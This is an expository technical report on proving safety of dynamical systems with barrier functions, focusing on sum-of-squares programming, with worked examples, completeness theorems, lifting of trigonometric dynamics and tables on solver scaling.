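# Verifying barrier functions: sum-of-squares, satisfiability and mixed integer methods compared with neural network verifiers

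## What is a barrier function, and what has to be proved about it?

A barrier function is a function of a dynamical system's state used to prove that the system is safe. It is nonnegative on a set of states where the system may stay and negative on the states it must avoid, and an inequality on its rate of change keeps its value from becoming negative once it is nonnegative. Control engineers use barrier functions in driver assistance, walking robots and quadrotors. The proof holds only if the inequalities are true at every state of a continuous region, and confirming this is a separate computational problem. Researchers have approached it with methods from algebra, logic, optimisation and neural network verification.

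### The safety question

The system obeys a differential equation x' = f(x). The state x is a list of n real numbers, such as positions, speeds and angles, and the vector field f gives the velocity of the state at each point. A path that follows f is called a trajectory. The problem also specifies an initial set X0, where the system may start, and an unsafe set Xu, where it must never be. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) defines safety as a property of all trajectories from X0 at all times t ≥ 0.

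Simulation cannot establish a property of that kind, because each run follows one trajectory for a finite time and X0 usually contains infinitely many starting states. Even after a million runs without a collision, a thin band of starting states between the samples could still lead to one. For systems with neural network controllers, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write that safety-critical use needs guarantees that "cannot be obtained through empirical testing alone".

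One alternative is to compute the set of states that the system can reach, or a larger set that contains it, and check whether that set intersects Xu. Nearly all methods for hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with discrete jumps) worked this way in 2004. That year, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie proposed avoiding this computation by looking for a function whose zero level separates the trajectories from the unsafe states. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007) extended the idea to systems with random disturbances, where the function gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching Xu.

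### Barrier certificates

The definition needs one piece of calculus. Along a trajectory x(t), the value B(x(t)) changes at the rate

∇B(x)·f(x) = (∂B/∂x1) f1(x) + ... + (∂B/∂xn) fn(x).

This is the Lie derivative of B along f. It is useful because we can compute it at any state from B and f, without solving the differential equation.

A barrier certificate is a differentiable function B that meets these conditions:

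- B(x) ≥ 0 at every x in X0;
- B(x) < 0 at every x in Xu;
- ∇B(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 at every x where B(x) = 0.

B is nonnegative where the system starts and negative in every unsafe state, so the system can reach an unsafe state only if B drops below zero. The last condition is meant to prevent that drop.

Sign conventions differ between papers. Throughout this report, B is nonnegative on the safe side. Prajna and Jadbabaie used the opposite sign, with B positive on the unsafe set and a Lie derivative of at most zero, and much of the later work on barrier certificates follows them. Replacing B by −B converts one convention into the other.

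### Why the inequalities imply safety

Let C be the set of states where B(x) ≥ 0. The set C is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C. If C is forward invariant, contains X0 and does not intersect Xu, then no trajectory that starts in X0 can reach Xu, so the system is safe.

A trajectory can leave C only through its boundary, where B = 0. There the gradient ∇B is perpendicular to the boundary and points into C. The Lie derivative is the dot product of this gradient with the velocity, so a nonnegative Lie derivative means the velocity points inward or runs along the boundary. Mitio Nagumo published the underlying theorem in 1942. In the version for smooth B given by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) in *Control Barrier Functions*, C is forward invariant exactly when ∇B(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point, provided that ∇B is nonzero there. Mathematicians rediscovered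 the result more than once, and Ames and colleagues count the 2004 barrier certificates among these rediscoveries.

Without the proviso about the gradient, a system can satisfy the conditions and still be unsafe. Let x' = 1 and B = −x^3, with the state starting at x = −1 and every x ≥ 1 unsafe. B is positive at the start and negative on the unsafe set. It is zero only at x = 0, where its gradient −3x^2 is also zero, so the Lie derivative there is zero and the third condition holds. Yet the state crosses x = 0 and reaches the unsafe set after two time units. *The Structure of Differential Invariants and Differential Cut Elimination* (2011) notes that the 2004 version, which imposes the derivative condition only where B = 0, needs a modification to be sound.

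One repair is to require a nonzero gradient on the boundary, as Ames and colleagues do. Another is to require a strictly positive Lie derivative there, as *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) does. This second condition goes back to Nagumo. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) contains a theorem of this form, with the sign reversed, that does not require B to be differentiable everywhere. A third repair, used in control barrier functions, is to impose an inequality on the Lie derivative over the whole region.

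### Control barrier functions

Many systems have an input that a controller can choose, such as a motor torque or a braking force. The usual model is x' = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the input, U is the set of allowed inputs and g describes how the input affects the state. The question is then whether some allowed input keeps the system safe.

Let S be the set of safe states. A differentiable function B is a control barrier function if the set C, where B ≥ 0, lies inside S and if at every x in C

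∇B(x)·f(x) + sup over u in U of [∇B(x)·g(x)u] + alpha(B(x)) ≥ 0.

The supremum is the value for the most helpful allowed input. The function alpha is an extended class K function, which means it is strictly increasing with alpha(0) = 0. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form of the definition, with the same sign.

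On the boundary, alpha(B) is zero, and the inequality reduces to Nagumo's condition for the best available input. Inside C, it allows B to fall at a rate of at most alpha(B). *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) describes the linear choice alpha(B) = γB as the most common. With this choice, if the controller keeps B' ≥ −γB, then B(x(t)) ≥ B(x(0))e^(−γt), so a B that starts positive can shrink towards zero but never reach it. The linear choice also rules out the misleading function −x^3, because 3x^2 is larger than γ|x|^3 just to the left of zero.

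Earlier definitions required B' ≥ 0 throughout C, which is safe but stricter than necessary. If B is a car's distance from an obstacle, for example, the car can never move closer to the obstacle, however far away it starts. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the alpha term to remove this restriction. Little is lost by using it, because a suitable alpha exists whenever C is closed and bounded, the gradient of B is nonzero on the boundary of C, and some controller keeps C invariant.

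According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), if the input is unlimited and ∇B·g is never zero on the region, the derivative inequality holds for any B, because a large enough input can always satisfy it. The check can therefore fail only if u is bounded or there are states where the input has no immediate effect on B. When each input has its own lower and upper limit, the supremum is reached by setting each input to its upper limit where its coefficient in ∇B·g is positive and to its lower limit where the coefficient is negative.

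If the system has no input, or the designer has already fixed the controller, the supremum disappears and the condition becomes ∇B·f + alpha(B) ≥ 0.

### A worked example

Consider the system

x1' = −x1 + x2, x2' = −x2,

with the states |x1| < 2 as the safe set. The candidate is B = 1 − x1^2 − x2^2, with alpha(B) = B. The set C is the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and any initial set inside that disc will do.

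Containment is immediate: B ≥ 0 forces x1^2 ≤ 1, hence |x1| ≤ 1, which is less than 2. For the derivative condition, the gradient of B is (−2x1, −2x2), so the Lie derivative is

−2x1(−x1 + x2) − 2x2(−x2) = 2x1^2 − 2 x1 x2 + 2x2^2.

Adding alpha(B) = 1 − x1^2 − x2^2 gives the inequality to be proved:

1 + x1^2 − 2 x1 x2 + x2^2 ≥ 0.

A human reader can finish the proof by noticing that the left side is 1 + (x1 − x2)^2, which is at least 1 everywhere. A program receives the expanded form, in which the term −2 x1 x2 can be negative, and has to find a proof from that.

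A safe set is in general not forward invariant, so a barrier function is used to mark out a smaller set that is. For example, B = 4 − x1^2 describes the safe set directly, but it is not a valid barrier function. At the state (2, 3), B = 0 and its Lie derivative is 2·4 − 2·2·3 = −4. The velocity x1' there is −2 + 3 = 1, so the state is leaving the strip.

### Finding a barrier function and checking one

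Finding a suitable B is called synthesis, and checking a given B is called verification. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) assigns the two jobs to separate programs. A learner trains a candidate on finitely many sample states. A verifier then either proves the candidate valid over the whole region or returns states where a condition fails, which the learner adds to its samples before trying again. The guarantee depends entirely on the verifier, so the learner's mistakes only make the process take longer. Other methods search and prove in one step, as Prajna and Jadbabaie did for polynomials with sum-of-squares programming.

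Verification is not the easy half. Prajna and Jadbabaie already remarked that even proving that a given function meets the conditions is hard. The reason is the form of the statement, which for a control barrier function reads:

for every state x, if B(x) ≥ 0, then x is in S and ∇B·f + sup[∇B·g u] + alpha(B) ≥ 0.

Checking a finite list of states cannot prove that the conditions hold for every state, but one violating state is enough to refute the candidate. Such a state x has B(x) ≥ 0 and either lies outside S or makes the left side of the inequality negative. Anyone can confirm the violation by substituting the state's values, as with (2, 3) above. Many verifiers therefore search for a violating state and treat a proof that none exists as a proof that B is valid.

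A violating state shows that the candidate fails, but the system may still be safe. Trajectories of the example that start in the unit disc never come near (2, 3), and the other candidate proves that they are safe. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) explains why a candidate can fail even when the system is safe. Ideally, B would only have to be on the safe side at every reachable state, but no procedure can check that effectively in general, so the usable definitions require a stronger condition. Failure to find a barrier function is likewise no evidence that a system is unsafe.

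A verifier is sound if it never accepts an invalid barrier function, and complete if it always reaches the right answer, given enough time. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the neural network verifier that Li and colleagues present, can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Peruffo and colleagues claim that their whole loop is sound but explicitly do not claim that it is complete, since the learner and the verifier may exchange candidates and violating states forever. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) calls a system of constraints complete if every polynomial barrier certificate satisfies it.

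### From polynomials to neural networks

For a long time the standard barrier function was a polynomial, because convex optimisation can search for a polynomial and prove its inequalities at the same time. However, the dynamics generally have to be polynomial as well, and the user has to choose the degree or the individual monomials in advance. If that choice is too restrictive, the search fails even where a barrier function exists.

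Neural networks relax both restrictions. A neural barrier function is a B represented by a network, and training can fit it to dynamics of almost any form. Dawson and colleagues also argue that networks scale better with the number of variables. Polynomials and networks can both approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but the number of monomials of degree up to d in n variables grows roughly as n^d, while the first layer of a network with d neurons has about nd weights. A general polynomial of degree 6 has 8,008 coefficients in 10 variables and 230,230 in 20. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 4,929 parameters with 10 inputs and 5,569 with 20. The comparison is loose because d is the polynomial's degree but the network's width, and a small parameter count does not show that a valid barrier function of that size exists.

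Training also gives no proof. It penalises violations at sampled states, and Dawson and colleagues stress that a penalty of zero is only statistical evidence of validity. The original certificate most needs samples where B = 0, but Peruffo and colleagues observe that these states form a set of zero volume, so a random sample almost never lands on it. They train on a belt around the set instead. Networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, y), have corners where the gradient does not exist, so conditions written for smooth functions need amending for them. Vertovec and colleagues call the check after training the main computational bottleneck of the approach, with the size of the network and the dimension of the state as the limiting factors.

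Four families of tools perform the check. Sum-of-squares programming uses convex optimisation over matrices to try to write a polynomial as a sum of squared polynomials, which would prove that it is never negative. Satisfiability solvers for real arithmetic, such as Z3 and dReal, decide whether any state satisfies the negated statement. Mixed integer programming uses integer variables to record which neurons of a ReLU network are on, then searches all the on-off patterns for the worst violation. Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds layer by layer through the network for a region of states, and splits the region when the bounds are too loose to decide the sign.

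## How does sum-of-squares programming prove that a polynomial barrier function is valid?

The proof in the worked example depended on rewriting 1 + x1^2 − 2 x1 x2 + x2^2 as 1 + (x1 − x2)^2. Sum-of-squares programming finds such rewritings by computer. A polynomial is a sum of squares (SOS) if it equals f1^2 + ... + fk^2 for some polynomials f1, ..., fk, and such a polynomial is nonnegative everywhere. The search for the squares is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

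### From squares to matrices

Let p be a polynomial of degree 2d, and let m(x) be the vector of all monomials of degree at most d. Then p is SOS exactly when

p(x) = m(x)^T Q m(x)

for some symmetric matrix Q that is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Such a Q is a Gram matrix of p.

The equivalence can be proved in both directions. If Q is positive semidefinite, it factorises as L^T L, so p is the sum of the squares of the entries of L m(x). Conversely, if p is a sum of squares fi^2, each fi has degree at most d, because the leading terms of squares cannot cancel. Each fi is therefore ci^T m(x) for some coefficient vector ci, and we can take Q to be the sum of the matrices ci ci^T, which is positive semidefinite because each of these matrices is.

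For the example, m = (1, x1, x2) and the Gram matrix is

| | 1 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **x1** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **x2** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the coefficients of 1, x1^2 and x2^2, and the two nonzero off-diagonal entries are each −1, half the coefficient of x1 x2. The eigenvalues, 0, 1 and 2, are all nonnegative, so the polynomial is SOS. The eigenvector (1, 0, 0), with eigenvalue 1, gives the square 1^2. The eigenvector (0, 1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2, gives 2((x1 − x2)/√2)^2 = (x1 − x2)^2.

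There was nothing to search for here, because six coefficients determined six matrix entries. From degree 4 on, different products of monomials can coincide, which leaves some entries free. Papachristodoulou and Prajna, in *A Tutorial on Sum of Squares Techniques for Systems Analysis*, work through the polynomial

p = 2x1^4 + 2x1^3 x2 − x1^2 x2^2 + 5x2^4

with m = (x1^2, x2^2, x1 x2). The term x1^2 x2^2 arises both as x1^2 times x2^2 and as the square of x1 x2, so the coefficients require only that 2q12 + q33 = −1. The choice q12 = 0, q33 = −1 fails, since a negative diagonal entry forces a negative eigenvalue. The choice q12 = −3, q33 = 5 succeeds and gives

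p = ½(2x1^2 − 3x2^2 + x1 x2)^2 + ½(x2^2 + 3x1 x2)^2.

An SDP solver makes this choice automatically. Matching each coefficient of p gives one linear equation in the entries of Q, and the solver looks for a positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies all of them. SOSTOOLS, a free MATLAB toolbox, translates the polynomial problem into an SDP, calls a solver and translates the answer back. Solvers compute in floating-point arithmetic, so an eigenvalue reported as zero may be slightly negative. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* therefore adds a symbolic check.

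Being SOS is a stricter property than being nonnegative. The two are equivalent for polynomials in one variable, polynomials of degree 2 and polynomials of degree 4 in two variables, but not in general. For example, Motzkin's polynomial x1^4 x2^2 + x1^2 x2^4 − 3x1^2 x2^2 + 1 is nonnegative by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means but is not SOS. SOS programming uses the stricter test because deciding whether a polynomial of degree 4 or more is nonnegative is NP-hard, whereas the computation needed for an SOS test grows polynomially with the number of variables when the degree is fixed.

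### Proving an inequality on part of the state space

Most barrier conditions have to hold only on some set of states. In the example, 4 − x1^2 must be positive wherever B ≥ 0. It is negative at x1 = 3, so it cannot be SOS.

A multiplier restricts the proof to the set where the inequality must hold. To prove that p(x) ≥ 0 at every x where g(x) ≥ 0, it is enough to find an SOS polynomial σ, the multiplier, for which p − σg is also SOS. Since p = (p − σg) + σg, and both terms are nonnegative wherever g is, p is too. Where g is negative, p may be negative.

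With p = 4 − x1^2, g = B = 1 − x1^2 − x2^2 and σ = 1, the identity is

4 − x1^2 − (1 − x1^2 − x2^2) = 3 + x2^2.

The right side is SOS, so 4 − x1^2 is at least 3 on the disc B ≥ 0. The disc therefore lies inside the safe set |x1| < 2.

The same method works for any semialgebraic set, meaning a set described by polynomial equations and inequalities. Each inequality gets its own SOS multiplier. Each equation h(x) = 0 gets a polynomial multiplier that can take either sign, because the product is zero on the set. The user chooses the degrees of the multipliers, and the solver searches for their coefficients and the Gram matrices together. It can do this because p − σg is linear in the coefficients of σ.

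### The 2004 program

Prajna and Jadbabaie combined these pieces into one search. Suppose that polynomial inequalities describe the region X under study (gX ≥ 0), the initial set (g0 ≥ 0) and the unsafe set (gu ≥ 0). With the sign of B reversed to fit the convention used here, and for a system without jumps, their program looks for a polynomial B, a polynomial λ, SOS multipliers σ0, σu and σX, and a number ε > 0 such that these three expressions are SOS:

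- initial set: B − σ0 g0;
- unsafe set: −B − ε − σu gu;
- derivative: ∇B·f + λB − σX gX.

The initial-set expression gives B ≥ 0 on X0, and the unsafe-set expression gives B ≤ −ε on Xu. The derivative expression gives ∇B·f ≥ 0 at states of X where B = 0. Its λB term is zero at those states, so λ may have either sign.

The system x' = 1 with B = −x^3 exposes a flaw in the 2004 theorem, which the multiplier λ also removes. The derivative expression gives B' ≥ −λB at every state of X, not only on the boundary, and the exponential bound for a constant γ also holds when λ varies, as long as the trajectory stays in X. Prajna repaired the theorem itself in his 2005 thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, by using the strict inequality on the boundary.

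The worked example passes with very simple multipliers. Take the disc of radius ½ as the initial set, so g0 = ¼ − x1^2 − x2^2, and take gu = x1^2 − 4. With σ0 = σu = 1 and λ = σX = 0, the three expressions are

- B − g0 = ¾;
- −B − ε − gu = 3 + x2^2 − ε;
- ∇B·f = x1^2 + x2^2 + (x1 − x2)^2.

All three are SOS for any ε up to 3.

Prajna and Jadbabaie use the term "convex form" for the problem with λ set to 0 in advance. All the unknowns then appear linearly, because B and ∇B·f are linear in the coefficients of B, and the multipliers are multiplied only by the known polynomials g0, gu and gX. The search for B is therefore a single SDP. Its solutions form a convex set, so the average of two valid barrier certificates is also valid. Fixing λ at any other value, such as the λ = 1 that corresponds to alpha(B) = B, also keeps the problem convex.

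A larger example comes from Prajna's thesis. The system is

x1' = x2, x2' = −x1 + x1^3/3 − x2,

the initial set is a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). With the sign reversed again, the certificate is

B = 13 − 7x1^2 − 16x2^2 + 6x1^2 x2^2 + (7/6)x1^4 + 3x1 x2^3 − 12x1 x2 + 4x1^3 x2.

B is about 3.2 at the centre of the initial disc and about −7.8 at the centre of the unsafe one. Its Lie derivative has a positive semidefinite 6 × 6 Gram matrix, which Prajna prints in full, so a reader can confirm the derivative condition by hand. The example is difficult for methods that compute reachable sets because some trajectories from the initial disc approach an equilibrium at (√3, 0) ever more slowly, so no finite time horizon covers them exactly. Prajna and Jadbabaie had already solved a version in which the coefficient 1/3 may vary by 10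 per cent either way, using a quartic B that also depends on the uncertain parameter.

For hybrid systems, the program uses one barrier function per mode. If the system can jump from state x in mode i to state x' in mode j, a further SOS condition requires Bj(x') to be nonnegative whenever Bi(x) is. The program treats disturbances as extra variables with their own inequalities and multipliers.

### When both B and its multiplier are unknown

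With λ = 0, B must not decrease anywhere in X. This condition is stricter than necessary, as it was in early control barrier functions, so a safe system may have no certificate of the chosen degree in the convex form. Leaving λ free relaxes the condition, but the term λB then contains products of unknown coefficients. For example, if B has the terms b0 + b1 x1 and λ has the terms l0 + l1 x1, the coefficient of x1 in λB includes b0 l1 + b1 l0. The problem is then bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either B or λ when the other is fixed but not in the two together, so an SDP solver cannot solve it directly.

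The usual approach is to alternate between λ and B. Prajna and Jadbabaie fix λ and search for B, then fix that B and search for a better λ, and repeat. Each step is an ordinary semidefinite program (SDP). They start with an easier version of the problem, for example one with a tiny disturbance, and enlarge the disturbance as the steps succeed.

The test case has three state variables and two modes. A controller switches on when |x1| approaches 1 and off when the state returns close to the origin, and the goal is to prove that |x1| never exceeds 5 under any disturbance of size up to 1. The certificate consists of polynomials of degree 4. With λ = 0, it proves safety only for disturbances up to 0.005. Optimising λ while keeping the same B raises the limit to 0.625, so the first B was valid for disturbances 125 times larger than could be proved with the convex form. Searching again for B with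 the new λ reaches the required 1.

Alternation is not guaranteed to find the best certificate, or any certificate at all for the problem of interest. It can stop where changing B or λ alone brings no improvement, even though changing both together would. It also needs a feasible starting point. The method remains sound because each accepted step has its own complete SOS proof.

### Control inputs and input limits

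For a control barrier function, the derivative condition asks whether some allowed input works at each state. The supremum over inputs is generally not a polynomial, so SOS methods replace it with a particular polynomial controller u(x), called a witness, and prove the inequality for that controller:

∇B·(f + g u(x)) + λB ≥ 0.

If the inputs have no limits and B is fixed, the unknown u(x) enters the constraints linearly, so one SDP can find it. The same SDP can also be read as checking the barrier condition only at states where ∇B·g = 0, because an unlimited input can satisfy the condition at every other state. In this reading, u(x) is the multiplier for the equation ∇B·g = 0.

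Input limits add conditions on the witness. Consider the one-dimensional system x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the candidate B = 1 − x^2 and the controller u = −x. The closed-loop velocity is zero, so the derivative condition holds trivially. It remains to show that u respects its limits wherever B ≥ 0, and the multiplier ½ does this:

1 + x − ½(1 − x^2) = ½(1 + x)^2 and 1 − x − ½(1 − x^2) = ½(1 − x)^2.

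The candidate 4 − x^2 fails for every controller, because at x = 2 even u = −1 leaves a velocity of +1. Without the limit on u, the controller u = −x would make that candidate valid as well.

Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, use this scheme when B and the controller are both unknown. Their input set is a polytope, described by inequalities Fj u ≤ ej. For each inequality, they require ej − Fj u(x) − μj B to be nonnegative on the safe set, where μj is an SOS multiplier. Unknowns are now multiplied together in three terms, μj B, λB and ∇B·g u. The algorithm alternates between updating B and updating the controller together with all the multipliers. It also requires the new B minus an SOS multiple of the old B to be nonnegative, which ensures that the certified set never shrinks between rounds.

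A polynomial witness can be a poor substitute for the best input, which often jumps between its limits. When B is fixed, one can instead give each corner v of the input polytope an SOS weight sv(x), with the weights never all zero at once, and prove that

the sum over v of sv(x)·[∇B·(f + g v) + γB]

is nonnegative wherever B ≥ 0. At each such state at least one bracket must then be nonnegative, so at least one corner is an input that works. The weights enter linearly, and the limits hold automatically because the corners satisfy them. The price is the number of corners, which is 2^k for k inputs with separate limits.

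The SOS proof also helps to set up the controller that runs on the robot. Chaubey and colleagues use a filter for this instead of the witness. The filter changes a nominal input as little as possible while keeping ∇B·(f + gu) + γB nonnegative, where γ is a constant. A further SOS program finds an upper bound on λ over the certified set. If γ is at least that bound, the witness makes the filter's expression at least (γ − λ)B, which is nonnegative, so some allowed input satisfies this basic condition at every certified state. The digital implementation holds each input for 0.05 seconds, so it needs an extra margin to cover the time between updates. In the simulations, they estimated that margin numerically but did not certify it.

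### A life-support system with ten state variables

The early examples had two or three state variables. In *Controlled Hybrid System Safety Verification* (2005), Glavaški, Papachristodoulou and Ariyur applied the method to a model of a crew cabin's air-recycling system. Two beds of adsorbent material take turns removing carbon dioxide from the cabin air. While one adsorbs, the other returns its remaining air to the cabin and then releases the carbon dioxide it has collected. A feedback controller sets the flow rates and controls when the beds switch. The researchers aimed to prove that carbon dioxide and oxygen concentrations stay within acceptable limits.

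The model has six modes and ten continuous state variables, with polynomial dynamics of degree at most 2. The switched system's equilibria had no closed-form description, which ruled out a conventional stability analysis, but a barrier certificate does not require them. Glavaški and colleagues looked for six quadratic functions, one per mode, with four SOS conditions on each, and fixed the multipliers for the jumps in advance to keep the search convex. They also rescaled the states, which had very different magnitudes, to avoid numerical problems.

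SOSTOOLS found a certificate. The derivative conditions were the hardest part, and Glavaški and colleagues describe the resulting SDP as at the limit of what solvers of the time could handle on a desktop computer. *Safety Verification of Controlled Advanced Life Support System Using Barrier Certificates* (2005) describes this case as the first SOS safety proof for a hybrid system with continuous dynamics of such high dimension. The proof applies to a simulated test-bed, and the two-page paper by Glavaški and colleagues does not print the six functions or the solver times, so readers cannot recheck the certificate from it.

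### Does a proof always exist?

An SOS search that fails at one degree may succeed at a higher one. Whether it is guaranteed to succeed at some degree depends on what is given.

Prajna's thesis reduces each barrier condition to the claim that a set of polynomial inequalities, such as g0 ≥ 0 together with B < 0, has no solution. If a given B is valid, these claims are true, and the Positivstellensatz, a theorem of real algebraic geometry, guarantees that each has an algebraic certificate. SOS programming finds the certificate once the degree bound is high enough, but the theorem gives no practical indication of how high that is.

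The simpler certificates of the 2004 program, with one multiplier per inequality, have a guarantee from Putinar's theorem. Let K be the set where g1 ≥ 0, ..., gk ≥ 0. If p is strictly positive on K, then

p = σ0 + σ1 g1 + ... + σk gk

for some SOS polynomials σ0, ..., σk. The theorem requires K to be compact (closed and bounded) and its description to be Archimedean, which means that N − |x|^2 has a representation of the same form for some number N. For a bounded set, the user can secure this by adding the inequality N − |x|^2 ≥ 0 with a large enough N.

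Putinar's theorem requires a polynomial to be strictly positive on the set, and a polynomial that is only nonnegative there may have no sum-of-squares certificate. For example, the inequality (1 − x^2)^3 ≥ 0 describes the interval from −1 to 1, and 1 − x^2 is nonnegative on it. Suppose that 1 − x^2 = σ0 + σ1(1 − x^2)^3, where σ0 and σ1 are sums of squares. Setting x = 1 shows that σ0 is zero there, and because σ0 is a sum of squares, that root is at least double. The whole right side then has at least a double root at x = 1, but the left side has only a single root, so no such identity exists at any degree. For 1.01 − x^2, which is strictly positive on the interval, Putinar's theorem guarantees that one exists.

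When B is not given, we need to know whether a safe system has a barrier certificate. In *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Rantzer (2005) proved that a system is safe exactly when some continuously differentiable B satisfies the convex form of the conditions, provided that X, X0 and Xu are compact and some continuously differentiable function strictly increases along the motion throughout X.

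A graph with four states motivates the proof. Its transitions are 1→2, 2→3 and 2→4, state 1 is initial, and state 4 is unsafe. A barrier function would assign each state a number that never decreases along a transition, with state 1 nonnegative and state 4 negative. The path 1→2→4 makes this impossible. If 2→4 is replaced by 4→2, the values 0, 0, 0 and −1 work. Finding such values is a linear program, and the dual problem is to find a unit of flow from state 1 to state 4. One of the two problems always has a solution, so either a barrier function or an unsafe path exists. The proof for continuous systems uses the same argument, with a density spread along trajectories in place of the flow.

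The theorem provides a differentiable B, but SOS programming needs a polynomial. If the dynamics are polynomial, the same assumptions guarantee that a polynomial barrier function exists. Adding a small multiple of the strictly increasing function and a small constant to B makes every inequality strict, so a polynomial that approximates the new function and its gradient closely enough on X also satisfies them all. If the descriptions of the sets are Archimedean, Putinar's theorem then gives SOS proofs of these inequalities. Under these assumptions, the convex 2004 program finds a certificate for every safe system at some finite degree.

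The requirement of a strictly increasing function rules out any region that contains an equilibrium, because the state does not move at an equilibrium, so no function of it can increase there. Prajna and Rantzer show that one can sometimes remove a neighbourhood of the equilibrium from X, provided that it does not touch the initial or unsafe set. This extension does not cover the worked example, because its equilibrium at the origin lies in the initial disc. The example still has a quadratic certificate, so the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary.

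In *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, Xue (2026) extends this kind of completeness to polynomial systems with continuous random noise. The goal is to verify that the probability of leaving a safe set before a fixed time stays below a threshold. That probability solves a partial differential equation, which Xue relaxes to inequalities. Xue proves that some polynomial satisfies them whenever the true probability is strictly below the threshold for every initial state. Solving SOS programs of increasing degree then finds such a polynomial.

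Xue's assumptions include a compact initial set, a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary, an Archimedean description of the sets, and noise that acts in every direction at every safe state. The noise condition excludes all deterministic systems and many mechanical models in which random forces disturb the velocity directly but affect the position only through the velocity.

### Dynamics that are not polynomial

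Robots rotate, so their equations contain sines and cosines, which are not polynomials. Lifting removes such terms exactly by treating them as additional state variables. Prajna's thesis gives the example x' = e^x. Setting y = e^x and applying the chain rule gives the polynomial equation y' = e^x x' = y^2, with the constraint y ≥ 0. A polynomial certificate in y is then a certificate in x that need not be polynomial.

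For a vehicle with heading θ and turning rate ω, the new variables are c = cos θ and s = sin θ. They obey c' = −sω and s' = cω, and the equation c^2 + s^2 = 1 is included in the SOS program with a multiplier that can take either sign. If nothing else depends on θ, it can be dropped, so the lifted model has one more variable than the original. The technique works when repeated differentiation produces only finitely many new terms, as it does for trigonometric functions, exponentials and roots.

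Lifting is sound because every trajectory of the original system satisfies the lifted equations and constraints. It can be conservative because the constraints may also allow states that match no state of the original system. In Prajna's example, the constraint y ≥ 0 does not relate y to x. The variables c and s avoid this problem because every point on the unit circle is the cosine and sine of some angle.

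The main alternative is to divide the range of θ into sectors, replace the sine and cosine in each sector with straight lines, and prove that the conditions hold for every approximation error within a known bound. Chaubey and colleagues compared the two approaches on a vehicle model with five state variables and a planar multirotor with six. Both had to avoid a circular obstacle. The barrier functions had degree 4 and the controllers degree 2. Coverage in the table is the share of states that the certificate proves safe, estimated from 10,000 random samples. Time is how long coverage took to come within one percentage point of its maximum.

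| System | Model of the dynamics | Coverage | Time (minutes) | Matrix blocks in the SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 4 sectors | 45.3% | 6.1 | 402 |
| Vehicle | 16 sectors | 51.1% | 32.8 | 1,314 |
| Vehicle | lifted | 55.9% | 5.9 | 135 |
| Multirotor | 4 sectors | 49.4% | 35.4 | 468 |
| Multirotor | 16 sectors | 51.9% | 170.3 | 1,524 |
| Multirotor | lifted | 56.0% | 114.4 | 156 |

More sectors reduce the approximation error, from 0.21 with four sectors to at most 0.019 with sixteen, but every sector adds its own conditions. Sectors also require a constraint that treats θ = π and θ = −π as the same heading. Without it, B had opposite signs at the two ends for 38.66% of 10,000 paired states. Lifting gave the highest coverage on both systems, but on the multirotor it took more than three times as long as using four sectors.

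The difference in coverage affected how often the vehicle reached its goal. In 500 simulated runs towards a goal behind the obstacle, the vehicle never collided under either certificate. It reached the goal within the time limit in only 92 runs with the filter based on 16 sectors, but in all 500 with the lifted certificate. On the multirotor the gap was small, with 366 and 386 successes in 443 runs.

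Chaubey and colleagues also lifted a method that avoids bilinearity. The method fixes a constant input, uses a convex program to find a barrier function for it, and adds barrier functions for other inputs until they cover most of a set of sample states. With 1,000 samples, the lifted version covered more than 99% of the test states on both systems, using 7 and 6 barrier functions and under half a minute of solver time each. The version with sectors covered 97.66% and 94.37%, using 26 and 15 functions and just under two minutes.

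## What limits sum-of-squares verification?

The most common obstacle to SOS verification is the growth in the number of monomials as variables are added. For example, lifting the vehicle model of Chaubey and colleagues from five variables to six raised the number of monomials available to a quartic B from 126 to 210. The method can also fail on a valid inequality that has no SOS proof, and it does not apply directly to neural barrier functions, because they are not polynomials.

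### How the semidefinite program grows

A polynomial of degree 2d in n variables needs a Gram matrix with one row for each monomial of degree at most d. There are C(n+d, d) such monomials, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, because each monomial corresponds to one way of dividing d units of exponent among the n variables and an extra box for unused units. The solver must also match every coefficient of the polynomial, which gives one equality constraint for each of the C(n+2d, 2d) monomials of degree at most 2d.

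| Variables | Degree | Rows of the Gram matrix | Distinct entries | Equality constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| 10 | 4 | 66 | 2,211 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 6 | 286 | 41,041 | 8,008 |
| 20 | 4 | 231 | 26,796 | 10,626 |
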